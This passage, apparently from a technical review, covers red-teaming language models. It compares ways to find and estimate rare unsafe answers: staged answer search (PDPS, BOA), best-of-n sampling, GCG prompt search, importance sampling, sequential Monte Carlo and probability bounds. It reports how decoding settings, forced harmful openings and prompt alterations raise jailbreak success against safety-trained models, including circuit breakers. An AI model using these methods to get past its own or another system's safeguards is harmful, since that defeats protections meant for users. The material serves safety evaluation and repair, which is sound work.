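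Several things can reduce this advantage. A refusal filter like the one in BOA greatly reduces the amount of text the judge has to process. A smaller judge uses less compute per token. A model also processes text faster than it generates it, because it can handle many input tokens at once, so judging takes a smaller share of the total running time than of the total operations.

PDPS would lose the advantage if it used a harm judge for pruning. The judge would have to score 1,024 partial answers at the first cut, 256 at the second and 64 finished answers at the end, for a total of 1,344 judgments. Completing the whole pool and judging every answer would take 1,024. The partial answers are shorter, but the judge's instructions may make up most of its input. With the lengths assumed above, generating and judging the whole pool would take only about 15% more compute than the search. Pruning with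 a noisy score would also discard some unsafe answers, so a judge of this size makes little sense for pruning. A probe on the model's internal states avoids most of the added computation.

Judging more answers can raise the measured success rate as well as the cost. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it will report a failure on 6% of safe prompts after 64 answers, on 19% after 208 and on 64% after 1,024. The ceiling for PDPS could therefore be too high, and so could the estimates for 208 sampled answers that depend on it. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), best-of-n sampling had the highest success rate of the attacks before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per prompt instead of stopping at the first.

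Where PDPS succeeded at all, it found more flagged answers per prompt than sampling did on nearly all sixteen pairs. But PDPS also selects for unusual text, which may cause more false alarms per answer. Hajra and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged answers a person would call unsafe.

### Saffron-1 and scoring at every token

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured what happens when a search calls its judge very often in *SAFFRON-1*. They used search as a defence rather than to look for failures, trying to find a safe answer after an attacker had forced the model to begin with a harmful opening. A low attack success rate is good here because it means the search usually returned a safe answer.

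Qiu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B and scored its text with Llama Guard 3 1B, a much smaller safety classifier. Each answer began with ten forced tokens, and the model could add up to 32 more. They compared best-of-n sampling, which returns the finished answer with the best safety score, with two methods that score partial answers: a beam search that ranks them by safety, and Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of them and explores the branches that have scored well so far.

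The next table gives the attack success rates when every method had the computing needed for 32 sampled answers.

| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Best-of-n sampling beat the two older, more elaborate methods on both test sets. In a separate test at about 90 trillion operations, its attack success rate was around 50%, compared with around 70% for beam search and around 80% for tree search.

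Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the computation needed for scoring. Best-of-n calls the classifier once per answer, while the other methods call it for each candidate at every token. By the formula for operations, a one-billion-parameter classifier reading 256 tokens does as much arithmetic as an eight-billion-parameter model writing 32. Unless the program can reuse earlier calculations, scoring one 256-token candidate takes as much computation as generating a whole answer in these tests.

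Exploring more candidates lowered the attack success rate but took much more computation. When beam search considered four continuations of each partial answer instead of two, the rate fell from 78.1% to 56.2%, while computation rose from 122 to 320 trillion operations. For tree search, looking two steps further ahead lowered the rate only from 90.6% to 87.5%. All four rates are multiples of 1/32, so this test apparently used 32 prompts, and the improvement for tree search came to one prompt.

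Their own method, Saffron-1, is a beam search with a scorer that needs less computation. They retrained Llama Guard on four million scores from the original classifier to predict the safety scores of all possible next tokens in one call. Saffron-1 also stores the calculations for text that several partial answers share, so it doesn't repeat them. It brought the attack success rate down to about 40% with 60 trillion operations, while the best older method needed about 190 trillion. Ranking partial answers by safety was therefore useful once scoring them took little enough computation.

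A search for unsafe answers could use the same scorer with the ranking reversed, but the results may not carry over directly. Stopping early saves little compute when answers are only 32 tokens long, and the forced opening made unsafe answers much more common than safe ones. Staged search also scores far less often. If the same classifier read 256 tokens after each 64-token block, scoring would take about half as much compute as generating the block. Scoring one candidate at every token would take 32 times as much compute as generating the text.

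## From one unsafe answer to an estimate of its probability

Finding an unsafe answer proves that ρ is above zero, but a developer deciding what to repair first also needs to know whether users will get one every hour or once in ten years. The share of unsafe answers among those the search finishes does not measure this frequency. Suppose PDPS starts 1,024 partial answers to a prompt with ρ = 0.002, and the two that would end unsafe both survive. They make up 3.1% of 64 finished answers, or 12.5% of 16. Both figures are far above ρ because the search chose which answers to finish. This selection bias grows as the selection rule improves.

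Dividing the number of unsafe answers found by the 1,024 starting answers gives 0.2%, which is correct in this case. But PDPS usually loses some unsafe answers, so on average this calculation gives ρ × r, where r is the retention rate. Copying survivors makes the estimate too high. In the earlier example with 64 copies of promising blocks, about 13 answers end unsafe, which gives an estimate of 1.3%, more than six times ρ.

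The simplest remedy is to sample complete answers from the original prompt and count the unsafe ones. Getting the standard error down to 10% of ρ takes about 100/ρ answers, which is 50,000 for this prompt and a million for one with ρ = 0.0001. The other methods are meant to estimate the same probability with less computation.

### Recording each answer's chance of survival

PDPS gives a partial answer that its rule rejects no chance of survival, so no later arithmetic can recover how that answer would have ended. A small change would fix this. Let the rule choose 48 of the 1,024 partial answers, and fill 16 more places at random from the other 976. Each random survivor then stands for 61 partial answers, and

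estimate of ρ = (unsafe among the 48 + 61 × unsafe among the 16) / 1,024

The estimate is unbiased: its average over many runs equals ρ, however good or bad the rule is. A single run can still be far off, because one unsafe answer in the random group adds six percentage points to the estimate. With several cuts, an answer's weight is the product of its weights at each cut.

### Importance sampling

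The same correction works when the tester changes how the answers arise. In importance sampling, the tester draws n answers from an altered model that fails more often, and gives each one the weight

w = p(answer) / q(answer)

where p is its probability under the tested model and q its probability under the altered one. Then

estimate of ρ = (sum of w over the unsafe answers) / n

Suppose the tested model has only two possible answers, a refusal with a probability of 99.9% and an unsafe answer with a probability of 0.1%. The altered model gives each answer half the time, so an unsafe answer has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of 100 draws are unsafe, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002 / 100, or 0.1%. The standard error is 10% of the estimate. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 draws to reach the same precision.

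The estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every unsafe answer that the tested model can. But it becomes unstable if the altered model favours some unsafe answers much more than others. For example, the unsafe answer might have two wordings, each with a probability of 0.05% under the tested model, while the altered model produces one 49.99% of the time and the other 0.01%. In about 99 out of 100 runs of 100 draws each, the rare wording never appears, and the estimate is about half the true value. In the remaining run, the rare wording appears with a weight of 5 and pushes the estimate above 5%.

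In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues separate the two sources of error:

variance / ρ² = (1/n) × [(1 − s)/s + D/s]

Here s is the share of the altered model's answers that are unsafe. D is zero if the altered model raises the probability of every unsafe answer by the same factor, and grows as the factors diverge. In the example with one unsafe wording, s is 0.5 and D is 0. With two wordings, D is about 1,250, and the variance is 2.5 times that of plain sampling with the same number of draws.

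Uneven weights are hard to avoid with long answers, because each weight is a product of one ratio per token. If the tested model gives each of 300 tokens a probability 2% higher than the altered model does, the answer's weight is about 380.

### Harmful answers at one in ten thousand

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful requests, sampling answers from a copy of each tested model that they had altered to comply more often. They could mix in some of the original model's token probabilities so that no answer became impossible. They could also switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, and from then on every ratio in the weight is 1. They tuned these settings on a tenth of the questions and used the same altered copy of each model for every question.

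The estimates matched those from plain sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. On the 313 StrongREJECT questions, most estimates from 1,000 altered answers were close to those from 10,000 plain ones.

The check is weakest for the rarest failures. A reference probability of 10⁻⁴ rests on a single harmful answer in 10,000, so the true probability could be anywhere from about 3 in a million to 6 in 10,000. The comparison also leaves out questions for which plain sampling found nothing harmful, which were a quarter of the questions for Llama 3.1 8B and four fifths for Olmo-3-7B. For one question about belittling people because of their gender, the method estimated 5 × 10⁻¹² on Phi-4 and exactly zero on Qwen2.5 7B. The true probability can't be zero, because the softmax gives every token a positive probability, and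 both estimates could be far too low if the altered copy rarely produced the wordings most likely under the original model. High estimates are easier to check. When Angell and colleagues used plain sampling on the paraphrases with the highest estimates, harmful answers appeared about as often as predicted.

With an estimate of ρ for each of many questions, a tester can forecast the worst of a new batch. If F is the share of questions with ρ at or below some level, then

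P(at least one of n new questions is above that level) = 1 − Fⁿ

If 1% of questions have a ρ above 10%, a batch of 100 includes at least one of them 63% of the time. Angell and colleagues calculated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases, and it predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. The forecast depends on new questions resembling the old ones, and attackers can choose questions that don't.

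### Events rarer than one in ten million

Yang and colleagues estimated much smaller probabilities, using events whose true probabilities they could check. Most of these events were artificial, such as a given token appearing among the next 50. A language model computes that token's probability at every step, even when the decoder picks another token, so ordinary samples yield a precise reference value, but no similar shortcut exists for harmful outputs.

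For each event, they trained a separate copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving away from the original. They asked how many samples each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true probability. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small, an early model with about 120 million parameters. The last column compares total compute, including the 300 training steps.

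| Event | Probability | Plain samples | Altered samples | Gain in computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,927 | 384 | 0.09 times |
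| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 2.6 × 10⁻³ | 1,156 | 96 | 0.02 times |

For single tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the average gain was above 800 at all three output lengths tested. The gain was far smaller for combinations of tokens, which can occur in more ways. In the last two rows, training took so much compute that the method needed 11 and 59 times as much as plain sampling. A prompt with ρ = 0.002 falls in the range of those two rows, so the method makes sense only for much rarer failures.

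Applying it to harmful answers would also require a training signal that the program can calculate from token probabilities. If the signal misses one kind of failure, the altered copy will rarely produce that kind. The estimate would then be too low, even though the weights of the answers the copy does produce can still look normal. Yang and colleagues also tested Gemma-2, with 2.6 billion parameters, and found large but generally smaller gains.

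### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo is a staged search that copies promising partial answers and keeps the record needed to correct for the copying. It doesn't require altering the model. Particle filtering, which Puri and colleagues used for mathematics problems, is one form of it. Each partial answer has a positive score, starting at 1 for an empty answer. Each stage has four steps.

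1. Extend every partial answer by a block.
2. Give each one a weight equal to its new score divided by its old score.
3. Record the average weight of the pool.
4. Draw a new pool with replacement, with chances proportional to the weights.

For finished answers, the new score is 1 if the answer is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. Multiplying all the recorded averages gives an unbiased estimate of ρ.

In the copying example, 1% of first blocks are promising, and these lead to unsafe answers 20% of the time. Suppose the program gives promising blocks a score of 0.2 and all others 0.001. The average weight after the first block is 0.00299, and promising blocks make up 67% of the new pool. About 13% of the finished answers are unsafe, each with a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5, so the second average is 0.669. Multiplying the two averages gives an estimated probability of 0.002, although unsafe answers are about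 67 times as common in the pool.

*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach for language models, using learned scores called twist functions. A twist function estimates the expected future value of a partial answer. If unsafe answers have value 1 and safe ones 0, the ideal twist function is g, the probability that a partial answer ends unsafe.

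One unsafe answer can also help bound ρ from above. Zhao and colleagues derive an upper bound on the logarithm of the quantity being estimated that requires one exact sample from the target distribution. An unsafe answer found by plain sampling is such a sample, but one found by PDPS isn't, because PDPS favours unusual answers.

Learning a twist function requires unsafe examples, which are as scarce here as for any learned estimate of g. The weighted ensemble of Liu and colleagues needs no training. After copying or dropping partial answers in a group, it divides the group's total weight equally among the resulting members. Suppose 10 of 1,024 equally weighted partial answers are promising, and the program gives them half of the places. Each of the 512 copies then has a weight of about 0.000019, and the 102 or so that end unsafe contribute about 0.002 to the estimate. Each member of the other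 group has a weight of about 0.0019, so a single unexpected unsafe answer there would nearly double the estimate.

Liu and colleagues prove that their estimate is unbiased for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it imprecise. In their test on toxic children's stories, the best grouping gave an estimate as precise as plain sampling with about twice as many samples. Grouping by toxicity score alone was only as precise as plain sampling with 0.38 times as many samples, and random grouping with 0.18 times as many.

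They also compared three methods on harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, each with a total of 1,024 samples and five repeats. The reference values are the plain sampling rates given earlier. The last column gives the calculated average and spread of results from 1,024 plain samples.

| Type of request | Reference | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble | Plain sampling (calculated) |
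|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18 ± 0.54% | 1.79 ± 0.63% | 2.23 ± 0.52% | 2.59 ± 0.50% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79 ± 0.42% | 2.13 ± 0.72% | 3.19 ± 0.76% | 3.79 ± 0.60% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57 ± 0.13% | 0.31 ± 0.07% | 0.25 ± 0.16% |

The weighted ensemble was the best of the three, but plain sampling would have been at least as accurate for the two more common failures. Illegal goods was the only category where the weighted ensemble varied less than plain sampling would have.

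The weighted ensemble does have a clear advantage when the definition of harm changes. In another story test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability of a toxic output from 0.004% to 0.029%. Estimates from the old samples were about 60% too low for importance sampling and twisted sequential Monte Carlo, because both methods had concentrated their samples on outputs that met the original definition. The weighted ensemble's estimates were off by at most 14%. A tester who expects to replace the harm judge could keep the weighted samples and score them again with the new judge.

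### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The tester chooses a score that rises towards the event and a series of levels L₁, L₂ and so on, ending at the event itself. Then

P(event) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂ | score ≥ L₁) × …

At each level, the program measures the share of its samples that pass, discards those that fail and copies the rest. Suppose there are six levels and 10% of samples pass each one, so the event's probability is one in a million. With 1,000 independent samples per level, the standard error is about 23% of that probability. Plain sampling would need 18.5 million samples to match that error. In practice, the samples are not fully independent, because copies start out identical.

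In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the internal numbers of models with one, two and four layers. Their task, taken from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025), is to estimate how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice. The score is the gap between that token's raw score and the highest raw score of any other token. The true probabilities, which Wu and Hilton measured with more than four billion random inputs, lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

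Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's method of extrapolating from internal numbers overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Splitting was closer on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu note that a developer who is most worried about underestimates may still prefer the method that overestimates.

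We can infer little from their results about unsafe answers to a fixed prompt, because the input is random, the decoding is greedy, and the event is a single token. The method also samples from a fitted approximation of the model's internal numbers, so its samples can include values that no text would produce. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) instead searches over prompts, keeping a fixed share of them at each level, so every point in the search is a real prompt.

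Searching over complete answers can also get stuck, because small changes to a text seldom turn one kind of answer into a very different one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, repeatedly alter a text and favour changes that raise its score. Yang and colleagues gave this method 38% more computing than their own, and it estimated moderately rare token events accurately but never found an event with a probability below about 10⁻⁵.

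### A guaranteed lower bound

A tester who has the model's token probabilities can compute the exact probability of each unsafe answer found. Different answers are mutually exclusive, so the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on ρ. This bound needs no correction for selection because it doesn't depend on how often the search found unsafe answers.

Cooper and colleagues use beam search to collect such answers for memorised text. They count a 50-token continuation as a match if it is within a few token edits of the original passage. Their search considers the 40 most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities as the decoder would, so the sum is exact for those decoding settings. It keeps 20 partial continuations, which yield up to 800 finished ones at the last step.

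In the example from *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text has a probability of 14.3%, and two near-copies have probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. Adding these gives a lower bound of 35.8%. On another passage, with a probability of about 1%, the lower bound was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. Finding that bound took about as much computing as drawing 20 samples, and 20 plain samples found no match. Cooper and colleagues calculate that plain sampling would need about 100,000 samples to reliably estimate a probability of 0.1%.

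This will probably not carry over to unsafe answers, because their probability is spread over a huge number of wordings, while a few close variants can hold most of the probability of a memorised passage. If 800 unsafe answers each have the probability of 10⁻²⁹ calculated earlier for one 300-token answer, their total is about 10⁻²⁶, which is a valid lower bound but too small to be useful. Edit distance also gives a definite test for a match, whereas a bound on the probability of an unsafe answer is only as reliable as the harm judge.

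A tester can get a more useful figure by keeping only the beginning of a found answer and sampling new continuations from it. In the toy vocabulary, suppose again that answers end unsafe 50% of the time after D, 1% of the time after C and never after A or B. A search returns an unsafe answer that starts with D, and the model gives D a probability of 1.9%. The tester samples 100 new continuations of D, and about 50 are unsafe, so answers starting with D contribute about 1.9% × 50%, or 0.95%, to ρ. The true ρ is 1.1%, and answers starting with C account for the rest.

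This figure is only an estimate, because with 50 unsafe continuations out of 100, the true share after D could be as low as 40%, which would put D's contribution at 0.76%. The tester must also leave the answer that the search found out of the count, since the search selected it for being unsafe. A longer beginning may lead to unsafe endings more reliably, but it is itself less probable.

### Bounds from both sides

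BEAVER, by Wadhwa and colleagues, adds an upper bound by tracking the total probability of answers it hasn't yet classified as safe or unsafe. It works for failures that a program can recognise in unfinished text and that later text can't undo, such as leaking an email address. Once a partial answer contains such a failure, its entire probability counts as unsafe.

Suppose D is such a failure by itself, and the program has confirmed that A and B are complete refusals. Then ρ is at least 1.9% and at most 16.1%, which it reaches if every answer starting with C fails. If memory runs short, the program can drop C, but C's 14.2% stays in the upper bound. Pruning therefore leaves the bounds wider but still correct.

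Wadhwa and colleagues tested 12 models on leaked email addresses, insecure code, stereotypes and toxic text, with up to 100 model runs per prompt. They called a prompt risky if the lower bound on its failure probability was above 10%. On six of the models, they compared BEAVER with a method that samples complete answers and adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones, using ten times as many runs.

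| Failure | Risky prompts, BEAVER | Risky prompts, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked email address | 54.5% | 54.7% |
| Insecure code | 25.0% | 8.8% |
| Stereotypes | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Toxic text | 10.3% | 4.0% |

The sampling method is a weak baseline because it ignores how often failures occur in the sample. A thousand model runs produce about 31 answers of 32 tokens. If a prompt leads to failures 10% of the time, 31 answers would include at least one failure 96% of the time. Counting failures would flag most of the prompts that BEAVER flags, but it can't give BEAVER's guarantee.

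The share of prompts certified as risky can also be low because the bounds are still wide. BEAVER certified 9% of the email prompts as risky for Llama 3.2 3B, against 66% for Llama 3.1 8B. Wadhwa and colleagues note that the search used nearly its whole budget on the smaller model without converging, so more computation would probably reveal more risky prompts.

The longest outputs in these tests had 48 tokens, and a threshold of 10% is 50 times the ρ of the example prompt. Harmful advice is also harder to recognise early than an email address. An answer can start by complying and then turn into a warning, so the program would often have to follow a partial answer to its end before counting any of its probability as unsafe.

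## Applying the search: settings, prompts and safety training

The unsafe probability ρ applies to one prompt, one model and one set of decoding settings. A developer who changes any of these can get a very different result from the same search.

### Decoding settings

Lin and colleagues ran BOA on Llama 3.1 8B with top-p at 0.8 and 0.9, top-k at 5, 10 and 20, and temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. Under the default settings (top-p 0.9, temperature 0.6), it found unsafe answers for 24% of the 128 prompts. Under top-k, it found unsafe answers for more than 90% of the prompts at every k tested.

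Top-p and top-k differ most when a model is nearly certain of the next token. If the token that opens a refusal has a probability of 97%, top-p at 0.9 keeps only that token, while top-k at 5 also keeps the next four, however unlikely they are.

BOA picks its opening tokens with equal chances, so this doesn't mean that users of a top-k service would often see unsafe answers. In the toy vocabulary at temperature 0.6, top-p at 0.9 rules out D, the unsafe opening. Top-k at 4 allows it, but a user would get it only about once in 420 answers, while ten of BOA's continuations would include it 94% of the time. When Beyer and colleagues sampled the same Llama model at temperature 0.7 with no cut-off, single answers to 100 HarmBench requests were harmful only 12% of the time. The prompts and the judge were different, but the gap between 12% and 90% is so large that Lin and colleagues' term for the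 top-k result, "catastrophic breakdown", seems too strong.

On 30 of the 128 prompts, BOA found no unsafe answer under the default settings but succeeded under any of the alternatives. Lin and colleagues take this as support for Huang and colleagues' earlier suggestion that safety training overfits to the default settings. Limited search time may explain part of the result. At the same temperature, every token allowed at a top-p of 0.8 is also allowed at the default of 0.9, so an unsafe answer available at 0.8 is nearly always available at 0.9 too. The default search probably ran out of time before reaching it, as it did on 89 of the 97 prompts where it found nothing.

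Whether unusual settings are a fair test depends on who controls them. None of the eight models in the BOA experiments uses top-k alone by default, although Gemma 3 and the Qwen models combine it with top-p. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can choose any settings, so for open models the widest settings are a fair worst case. Hosted models may not allow that choice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, the service returns an error if a request sets sampling parameters, so the provider's own settings are the relevant ones there.

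PDPS raises the same question, because its experiments sampled from the full vocabulary at temperature 1. To check whether a failure found this way could occur on a service, a tester can see whether the service's settings would allow each token in the answer. Long answers will nearly always fail this check. If the settings cut off 2% of the probability at each step, a 300-token answer sampled without a cut-off has a 0.2% chance of passing, while its first ten tokens have an 82% chance. It makes more sense to check only the opening and then sample new continuations from it under the service's settings.

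A higher temperature also helps only up to a point. With 1,000 answers per request, Beyer and colleagues got unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 8B to 61% of the requests at temperature 0.7 and 71% at temperature 1. Above 1, success dropped sharply as the answers became incoherent. On Qwen2.5 7B, Hajra and colleagues saw such a drop with PDPS but not with plain sampling. The models may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different judges, and the StrongREJECT judge that Beyer and colleagues used gives little credit to useless answers.

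### Altering the request

The wording of a request can greatly affect success rates, as results for Qwen3 32B show. On 100 AdvBench requests, sampling 1,024 answers per request succeeded on 56%, and PDPS with 64 answers succeeded on 43%. Hajra and colleagues then added to every request the same short phrase, which earlier research had found to make models more compliant. The success rate rose to 100% for PDPS and from 15% to 99% for sampling 64 answers. A single greedy answer to each altered request succeeded on 64%, a higher rate than sampling 1,024 answers to each original request.

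The alteration also removed nearly all of PDPS's advantage. With altered prompts, PDPS succeeded on one more prompt in 100 but used about three times as many tokens. Staged search is most useful for requests that a tester wants to leave unchanged, for example to find out what ordinary users might see.

Altered prompts don't always make a model fail as easily. Lin and colleagues took prompts from two published attacks and compared one greedy answer with a BOA search. The Llama model in this table is apparently the 8B version.

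| Model | Original request, BOA | Altered request, one greedy answer | Altered request, BOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 24.2% | 25.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.1% | 13.3% | 46.9% |

On both models, altering the request and searching the answers together found more unsafe outputs than either did alone. Lin and colleagues conclude that judging an attack by the greedy answer badly underestimates it. They are right, but BOA also had up to ten minutes per prompt, and sampling a few more answers would probably have produced some of the gain.

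### Does prompt search find less?

Hajra and colleagues claim that prompt search alone finds fewer failures than answer search and takes more computing. They tested five prompt-search methods on Qwen2.5 7B with AdvBench. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose tokens to append to the request, did best and succeeded on 48% of requests. The other four succeeded on 15% to 29%. With 16 answers per request, plain sampling succeeded on 49% and PDPS on 71%.

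But the prompt-search methods were scored on a single answer to each prompt they produced, while the other methods had 16 attempts. GCG with one answer did about as well as sampling with 16. When Hajra and colleagues sampled more answers to the altered prompts from three of the prompt-search methods, the success rate rose steadily.

Beyer and colleagues provide the data for a fairer test. They tested four models on 100 HarmBench requests, and two of the models had extra safety training. One was a Llama 2 7B trained on Qi and colleagues' examples, which start harmfully and turn into refusals. The other was a Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful output. The next table compares 1,000 answers to the original request with 50 answers to a prompt produced by 250 steps of GCG, all at temperature 0.7.

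| Model | Original request, 1,000 answers | Original request, 22,000 answers (estimate) | GCG prompt, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45% | 59% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 76% | 79% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers | 9% | 15% | 11% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra training | 9% | 15% | 52% |

The middle column is there because prompt search takes a lot of computing. On Llama 3.1 8B, 250 steps of GCG take about as much as generating 22,000 answers of 256 tokens. The estimates assume that the share of unbroken requests keeps falling by the same factor for every tenfold increase in answers, as it did between 100 and 1,000. Where success is still rare, it may grow faster than the estimates assume, to perhaps 27% on the last two models.

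At roughly equal computing, prompt search clearly beats plain sampling on Gemma and the Llama 2 model, and the two are about level on Llama 3.1. With circuit breakers, 250 steps of prompt search achieved hardly more than 1,000 plain answers and used far more computing. In another set of results in the same paper, GCG scores 73%, 65%, 12% and 37% on the four models, which would put plain sampling ahead on Llama 3.1 but leave the other comparisons much the same. The claim by Hajra and colleagues holds for single answers on the model they tested, but not for prompt search in general.

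### Dividing the computing

Most testers can use both prompt search and repeated sampling of answers. Beyer and colleagues study how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the two. In their experiments, one step of prompt search took as much computing as sampling 35 to 392 answers, depending on the search method. For the method GCG, the figure was 92, so skipping two of 250 steps frees enough computing to sample 184 answers.

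Most published attacks use almost all their computing on the prompt and then generate one greedy answer. The mix that matched their level of harm with the least computing sampled 100 to 200 answers and took far fewer steps on the prompt. In the best cases, it used about a hundredth of the computing. For higher levels of harm, the best number of answers was close to 500, the most tested. Sampling all the answers at the end worked about as well as spreading them over the search.

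Part of the reason is that many prompt searches barely improve the prompt. When Beyer and colleagues drew 50 answers at every step, only GCG and, to a lesser extent, an attack called PAIR consistently improved their prompts during the search. Some of the other attacks' apparent progress probably came from having more attempts. Even GCG worked mostly by making refusals rarer. When the model complied, its answers were about as harmful at the end of the search as at the start.

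Another experiment gave GCG a different goal. The usual goal is to make a particular compliant opening more likely. The new goal is to make the first token of the answer as unpredictable as possible, which takes probability away from the usual refusals without specifying what should replace them. After five steps and 50 answers, the new goal broke 64% of the requests on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 46% for the usual goal. The same compute would produce about 480 plain answers, which would break about 56% of the requests by the trend above. With only 100 requests, this eight-point gap could be chance, but a short prompt search with the new goal seems at least as effective as spending the same compute on plain answers. After 250 steps, the two goals did about equally well.

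The number of answers can also change which model looks safer. Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B failed less often than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer (25% against 32%) but more often with 50 answers (73% against 65%).

Two people reread 400 flagged answers to check whether repeated sampling had only found more answers that the judge wrongly flagged. They agreed with the judge on 59% of the single greedy answers, and on 54% of those that were the only flagged answer in a larger sample. Correcting for this lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 65% to 62% with 50 answers, and from 32% to 25% with one. The correction is small for 50 answers because most successes included several flagged answers, which are unlikely to all be mistakes if the judge's errors are independent. If the judge consistently misclassifies one kind of answer, its errors are not independent, and the true correction could be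 larger.

### Access to the model

PDPS needs the model's internal numbers and its token probabilities. A model's developer has access to both, and so does anyone with an open model's weights. For closed models, Hajra and colleagues suggest that the closed model could generate the text while a separate open model scores the partial answers. They leave testing this to future work.

The scoring would probably work reasonably well. A second model can distinguish a refusal from an answer that has begun to comply, and with λ at 64 the quality score hardly affects the selection, so a poor substitute for that score would make little difference.

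Generating the text is harder, because the service has to continue a partial answer that the tester sends back. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models return an error if a request supplies the beginning of the answer. An outside tester who can't continue partial answers has to sample complete ones, which is best-of-n sampling. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the tester also can't change the sampling settings. Developers of these models can still run a staged search internally.

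Claude Sonnet 5.5 also returns an error if a request tries to switch off its reasoning. Models that reason before they answer pose a problem for PDPS even when the tester has full access, because the first block of 64 tokens would contain only the beginning of the reasoning. Suppose the reasoning takes 500 tokens and the search waits until 64 tokens of the answer have appeared. With the rest of the schedule for 64 answers unchanged, the search uses 618,496 tokens, while completing all 1,024 answers would take 1,036,288. The search then uses 60% as many tokens as completing every answer, up from 20% without the reasoning, so the selection rule would have to keep more than 60% of the unsafe answers to beat plain sampling. Pruning earlier would make sense only if the reasoning shows what the model will decide. Hajra and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models, which can reason before answering, but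 don't report whether that mode was on.

### How varied the unsafe answers are

A developer repairing a model needs more than one example of each failure, and twenty different bad answers are probably more useful than twenty copies of the same one. Hajra and colleagues measured the variety of the unsafe answers to each prompt in nine ways. The next table shows two of these measures, averaged over the four test sets, with 64 answers per prompt. One is the distance in meaning between answers, calculated from vectors that a separate language model produces for each answer. The other is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

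| Model | Distance: sampling | Distance: diverse beam search | Distance: PDPS | Distinct pairs: sampling | Distinct pairs: PDPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

PDPS had the largest distance in meaning on every model and every test set. This result is more convincing because the vectors used to measure distance came from a different model from the one that guided the search. If the same model had done both, PDPS would have scored well almost by construction.

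Measured by wording, the answers PDPS found were sometimes no more varied than those from plain sampling. Hajra and colleagues explain that such measures capture surface differences and miss differences in meaning. A measure based on word pairs may also slightly understate the variety of PDPS's answers, because PDPS usually found more unsafe answers per prompt than sampling did, and a larger body of text on one topic repeats more word pairs.

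Distance is still an imperfect measure of how many different failures a method found. An incoherent answer that the judge wrongly flags is far from the other answers and raises the average, and PDPS favours unusual text. None of the nine measures counts distinct failures, but sorting a sample of answers by hand into types of harm would show how many each method found.

### Training on the unsafe answers

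The most practical result in the PDPS paper comes from testing whether unsafe answers can be used to repair a model. Hajra and colleagues collected unsafe answers with each of three methods, 64 answers per prompt, and trained a model further with these as negative examples and the model's own refusals as positive ones. They trained for 25 rounds using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt, and LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tested each version by drawing 64 plain samples per prompt.

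| Source of the unsafe examples | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| No further training | 75% |
| Diverse beam search | 41% |
| Best-of-n sampling | 36% |
| PDPS | 24% |

PDPS examples lowered the rate by 51 percentage points, compared with 39 for sampling and 34 for diverse beam search. The rate that remained was 33% lower than with sampling and 41% lower than with diverse beam search, but the paper's abstract presents these percentages as differences in the size of the reductions.

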